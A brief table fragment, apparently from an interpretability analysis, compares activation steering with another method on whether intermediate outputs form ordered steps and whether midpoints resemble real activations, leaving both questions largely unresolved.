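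| Step | None exist | Steering gives ordered intermediate answers | Unresolved; the two methods may be changing different properties |
| Output in the middle resembles neither endpoint | None exist | Midpoints are far from real activations | No conclusion about the two conditions |
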